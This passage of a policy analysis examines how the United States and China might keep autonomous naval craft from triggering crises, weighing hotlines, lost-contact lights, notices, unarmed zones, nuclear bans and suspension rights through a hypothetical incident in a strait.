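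Lonergan argues that these steps should be judged as confidence-building measures, which have the modest purpose of making each side less opaque to the other and giving them a way to talk. They would be worthless as arms control, because they wouldn't slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

This seems the right standard. The agreement doesn't restrict any weapons, as critics complain, but neither did the 1963 hotline, which helped Johnson explain the flight of American aircraft in 1967. The standard is still hard to meet. The hotline had designated terminals and an obligation to deliver messages promptly, whereas the 2026 announcement establishes only an intention to have a channel. China has also often treated military links as a reward for good behaviour. Even if officials met by November as planned, an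 exchange of views about the risks of superintelligence would not establish whom a captain should call about a boat.

The two governments may also want different things from the talks. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party as well as to international security. Chinese officials could therefore value the talks for reasons that have little to do with naval incidents. Those other interests might keep the talks going when military relations are bad, or fill the agenda with other subjects.

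### Rules for everyone

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses of military AI and for states to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear use, but the version states endorsed that November dropped this. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia did not join, so in the strait it would apply to the American fleet at most.

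The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, might have produced a stronger rule. The convention binds its parties and applies in war, but it has no provisions on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations at the November 2026 conference. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote, but it would not bind states that stayed out.

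This outcome did not surprise Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that on 30 June he called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current political climate. Geiss did see broad agreement that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that states should keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The last point goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed and is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's description of its own work.

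Even a successful treaty might have done little for crisis stability. The convention deals with weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, so the talks have concentrated on protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for attacks. Enemy warships are lawful targets in war, so an autonomous boat that reliably distinguished a destroyer from a ferry could comply fully with humanitarian law and still sink the destroyer while both governments were trying to end the fighting.

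### Which breaches a rival could see

The table compares the rules on four points. The last column is a judgement about what the other side could observe during a crisis.

| Rule | Binding? | Applies in war? | Who can set it aside? | Would a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | On the US military only | Yes | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive | Rarely |
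| US-China memoranda of 2014 and 2015 | No | Meant for peacetime | Either government | Usually, for crewed ships and aircraft |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | No | Meant for peacetime | Any navy | Usually, for crewed ships |
| 2024 statement on nuclear use | No | Yes, with no stated exception | Either government | Almost never |
| 2026 dialogue and channel | No | Not specified | Either government | Yes, if nobody answers |
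| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Any state that endorsed it | Rarely |
| General law of war | Yes | Yes | No state can lawfully suspend it | Sometimes, after an attack |

Breaches of the agreements on ships and aircraft are the easiest to see, because crews can film a dangerous pass or a light aimed at the bridge. But those agreements don't cover uncrewed vessels and were not meant to govern a war. The limits that still apply in wartime mostly concern software settings, orders and decisions made in private. If an American admiral switched a fleet to its autonomous mode, a Chinese captain might first learn of it when the boats opened fire.

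The general law of war is more durable than the other rules, but it does not protect the ships that matter most in this kind of crisis. Before fighting begins, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force should restrain both fleets. But a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and the United States has long claimed a right to act when an attack is imminent. A captain who mistakenly thinks boats are attacking will probably also think the law permits firing on them.

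If the new channel failed, the caller would know at once but would not know why. After the 2001 collision, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours, and no attack followed. A government that had just lost several boats would have to judge whether a similar silence meant that Beijing was still establishing the facts or had already reached a decision.

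## Could safeguards be designed to hold in a crisis?

Thomas Shugart's 2024 study for CNAS sorts facts about uncrewed craft by whether the other side could readily check them, and recommends basing agreements on the ones it could. For example, a captain can film a rival boat that passes too close, but can't see whether its software is set to let it choose its own targets.

| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
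|---|---|
| Where a craft is and how it moves | Whether software or a distant operator controls it |
| Its markings and lights | When it will open fire if something threatens it |
| What it broadcasts, by voice or as data | How its owner would react to losing it |
| How it behaves in routine encounters | Which state owns it, and whether a company runs it for that state |
| Whether it is armed, if the weapons are visible | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
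| | How many such craft are in the area |

A navy can use radar to check whether a rival's boat is where it reports itself to be. But it can't see whether the rival is keeping a promise that a person will approve every shot, so it falls back on its general opinion of the rival, which is likely to be at its worst in a crisis. A boat that reacts unusually fast then looks like proof of cheating. The accused navy can't clear itself without opening its software to inspection, and even that would prove little, because it could change the software the next day.

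A useful safeguard has to reveal something that helps predict what a boat will do next. Some facts are easy to check but don't help much with that prediction. In October 1973, for example, a Soviet cruiser could keep a safe distance from an American carrier and still be ready to sink it.

### Rules for machines that meet

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement". The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around a rival's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. Militaries could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline to ask about a craft's behaviour during an incident. The rules would cover what a craft visibly does, so nobody would need to read its code.

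Two models for such safeguards are the Incidents at Sea Agreement and prize law. From the twelfth century, prize law governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves and how captors treated crews. Governments could not reach captains at sea, just as they cannot reach a boat with a jammed radio, so captains needed rules before they left port.

Horowitz and Scharre favor rules that harm the state that breaks them. An army that kills enemies who try to surrender, for example, gives the rest a reason to fight to the end. Prize law stopped working this way in the First World War, because a submarine that surfaced to comply could easily be sunk.

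A rule against firing first may have the same weakness. Under a "shoot-second posture", a state would announce that its autonomous boats fire only if someone fires at them. If every navy followed this rule, and the boats could recognise an attack correctly, no boat would start a battle. But CNAS concluded in 2024 that the side that first attacks effectively usually wins in naval missile warfare. A navy that expected a salvo would have a strong reason to drop the rule, and its rival couldn't see the change.

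### Signals and notices

CNAS's 2021 paper also considers marking craft with paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to let another pilot see the missiles underneath, but a light that means "autonomous" doesn't prove that the craft is autonomous. Observers might also misunderstand the signal, since even operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. A signal that people trust but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

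A light that means "this boat has lost contact with its operator" would be more useful. Crewed ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they can't manoeuvre as the rules require. An uncrewed boat could switch on a similar signal when its link fails, without waiting for an official to decide.

Shugart proposes a way for the owner to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Rivals already exchange some military notices. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) points to agreements between Russia and China, and between India and Pakistan, to announce missile launches in advance. China hasn't joined the 145-member multilateral code on such notices, but its agreement with Russia shows that it doesn't object to them in principle. Missile tests are planned, so notice of them can go through several offices, but a notice about a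 stray boat would have to reach the nearest ship within minutes.

CNAS's fuller package would give uncrewed craft radio frequencies for communicating with crewed ships and aircraft. It would also have each side avoid blinding the other's uncrewed craft or jamming their control links. That rule could prevent some losses of control, but a navy would probably abandon it early in any fighting because jamming is one of its main defences.

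### Zones and nuclear weapons

Keeping autonomous craft out of a disputed area altogether would prevent some incidents, but a government may fear that staying away weakens its territorial claim. Shugart suggests the milder step of allowing these craft into certain areas only if they are unarmed. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on permanent zones, so one or both militaries could instead announce zones when tensions rise.

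An unarmed boat can't fire by mistake, even if its software misidentifies a target and the two sides can't reach each other by telephone. But an armed boat could stray into the zone from outside. At 30 knots it would cover 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so the zone would need to extend well beyond the ships it was meant to protect.

CNAS also recommends that neither side put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels. The 2021 version covered only craft designed to return, such as bombers, and excluded missiles. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed craft of this kind, though Russia was reportedly developing an underwater one. An American promise to follow this recommendation would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons.

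Nuclear weapons are in the table's second column, so this proposal breaks CNAS's rule of preferring measures that can be checked. In its favor, most navies would give up little. A captain who had to sink or capture a stray boat would also have less reason to fear that it carried a nuclear warhead, provided he believed the promise.

### Acting without China

Shugart would have the United States first declare that it will apply its existing safety agreements to uncrewed craft. CNAS lists nine countries that could make similar declarations, including Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Small amendments to the US-Chinese agreements would follow, then the fuller package.

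Shugart accepts that a unilateral American promise could increase Chinese suspicion. According to CNAS (2022), retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid multilateral talks on limiting autonomous weapons. A promise about visible conduct has a better chance of being believed than a statement of principles, because Chinese crews could see whether American boats kept it. Washington could also adopt the lights and notices by itself, but it couldn't make Chinese ships stop jamming or make Chinese officials answer the telephone.

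### Two proposals from one dialogue

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gave an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the United States and China could take. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University take part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

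AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

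Most of the limits on cyberattacks and nuclear decisions belong in the second column of the table. A government may detect an intrusion into its command network without being able to tell whether a person launched it.

In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Dr. Greitens similarly says that any use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify". Sisson's rule could even make an intrusion more alarming, because the victim might conclude that a person must have ordered it.

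Jiang's hotline would reduce that danger by letting a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is still investigating may be the most useful, because that is often all a government can honestly say in the first hour. After the Vincennes shootdown, for example, Washington's first account was wrong, when it could have truthfully said that it was still investigating.

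Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear issues.

### Thirty minutes in the strait

These ideas have had little testing. Founders Pledge reports that after CNAS's 2023 workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the years before. A hypothetical incident can at least show where these measures might fail.

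An American destroyer is patrolling the strait with twelve uncrewed boats, some of them armed. A Chinese frigate is a few miles away with its own uncrewed boats. No unarmed zone is in force. At minute 0, a fault cuts one armed American boat's radio link and disrupts its navigation. At minute 6, the boat's software misidentifies a helicopter taking off from the frigate as a missile, and the American boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed boat.

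| Minute | Without the measures | With the measures | What the measure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The frigate sees an armed boat turn towards it | The boat also shows its lost-contact lights | Working lights and a lookout who knows them |
| 2 | American operators try to restore the link and tell nobody | The destroyer radios that the boat is out of control and that the frigate may sink it | A working link, a willing recipient and a truthful message |
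| 4 | The frigate prepares to launch a helicopter to investigate | The frigate does the same, turns away and asks its superiors for permission to fire | Superiors who answer quickly |
| 6 | The boat fires, and an attack may have begun | The boat fires, but the captain already has a warning about it | A truthful message |
| 7 | The captain must decide whether to fire at the whole American group | The other eleven boats stop and turn away, and he sinks only the stray | Working links to the eleven boats |
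| 15 | Washington looks for someone in Beijing to call | Washington confirms the destroyer's message through an agreed channel | A working link, a willing recipient and a truthful message |
| 30 | Both sides may be moving more forces | Both sides may still be doing so, but with an explanation to check | Evidence that fits the explanation |

The measures give the captain a reason to treat the shot as one boat's failure, though they don't prevent it. Most of that help comes from the ships nearby. The measures would help less if the boat's radio worked and only its targeting software was faulty, because the lights would stay off and the American crew would learn of the problem only when the missile launched.

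The call at minute 15 is the least dependable step. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans in November for a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. But Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted by AsiaOne, says China's leaders may take days to decide on a response. One remedy is to talk regularly before a crisis, as the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) suggests. Officers who have already exchanged routine notices would at least know whom to call and what they could say without new instructions.

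### When the notice might be a lie

An attacker could send an "out of control" notice to make its victim hesitate. Suppose that after the shot the captain puts the chance of a real attack at 40 per cent, and that the Americans would send a notice in 90 per cent of accidents and, as a trick, in 60 per cent of attacks. Of 100 such shots, 54 would be accidents with a notice and 24 would be attacks with one. A notice would therefore lower the chance of an attack only from 40 per cent to 31 per cent (24 of 78).

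The captain learns much more if the other boats turn away, because retreating would spoil an attack. If they turn away in 90 per cent of the accidents with a notice but only 10 per cent of the attacks with one, seeing them do so lowers the chance of an attack to about 5 per cent. Permission to sink the stray boat is weaker evidence, since an attacker with many cheap boats could lose one and still attack.

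With the same invented figures, the chance of an attack rises to 73 per cent if the captain expects a notice and none comes. Jamming could therefore make an honest navy look guilty by blocking its notice, which is a good reason to use lights as well as radio messages.

### When someone breaks a rule

CNAS warns that a violation during a crisis could seem to justify "compensatory escalation". If the United States has promised that its boats won't fire first and a stray boat does, Beijing can present a harsh reply as enforcement of an agreement. One broken rule can also weaken others, as happened on the border between India and China.

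But sinking a boat would be serious with or without an agreement. The danger an agreement adds comes mostly from smaller breaches, such as a boat passing too close, and the American and Soviet navies showed that officers can handle many of those through complaints and yearly reviews. A new agreement could require that military consultations come first whenever the owner promptly reports a breach. This would give a government reluctant to fight a respectable reason to wait, though it wouldn't restrain one that wanted to fight.

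### Who gains from openness

Chinese officials tend to think verification helps the stronger side. CNAS traces this partly to some Chinese experts' belief that Washington misused arms-control verification to gain an opening into Soviet society. Beijing also tends to want trust before verification, and prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

Measures based on lights, positions and behaviour avoid part of this problem because they need no inspectors. They still favour whichever navy has better sensors, and advance notice of deployments could reveal plans. Measures drafted by a regional naval forum might therefore suit Beijing better than an American draft. But a zone close to China in which both sides disarmed their boats would favour Beijing, which would still have its missiles ashore.

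### The right to suspend

CNAS would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from most of the fuller package at any time. A critic could fairly object that a promise is worth little if a government can cancel it just when it becomes inconvenient. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, hopes that confidence-building measures can prevent escalation even during armed conflict, but there is much less hope of that with this exemption.

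The reply is that governments will drop the rules under enough pressure anyway, and that it is safer if they do so openly. In 1939, for example, a German naval memo suggested that captains falsify their diaries. A navy that can lawfully withdraw has less reason to lie, and its rival at least knows that the old rules no longer apply. A waiting period would make announcing a withdrawal look less like preparation for an attack, but a navy that expected to be attacked that night wouldn't accept one. It might agree more readily to suspend some measures and keep others, for instance resuming jamming while still sending notices about stray boats.

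CNAS makes an exception for the ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, which neither side could suspend. Governments may want to use ordinary drones to apply pressure without killing anyone, but nuclear-armed drones are no use for that. If the ban could lapse with the other rules, a navy that suspended them only to harass its rival more freely would also be signaling that any of its uncrewed boats might now carry a nuclear weapon, and the rival would have a reason to hunt them all. The exception can't prevent secret cheating, but it lets a government suspend the lesser rules without raising the fear that its boats are nuclear-armed.
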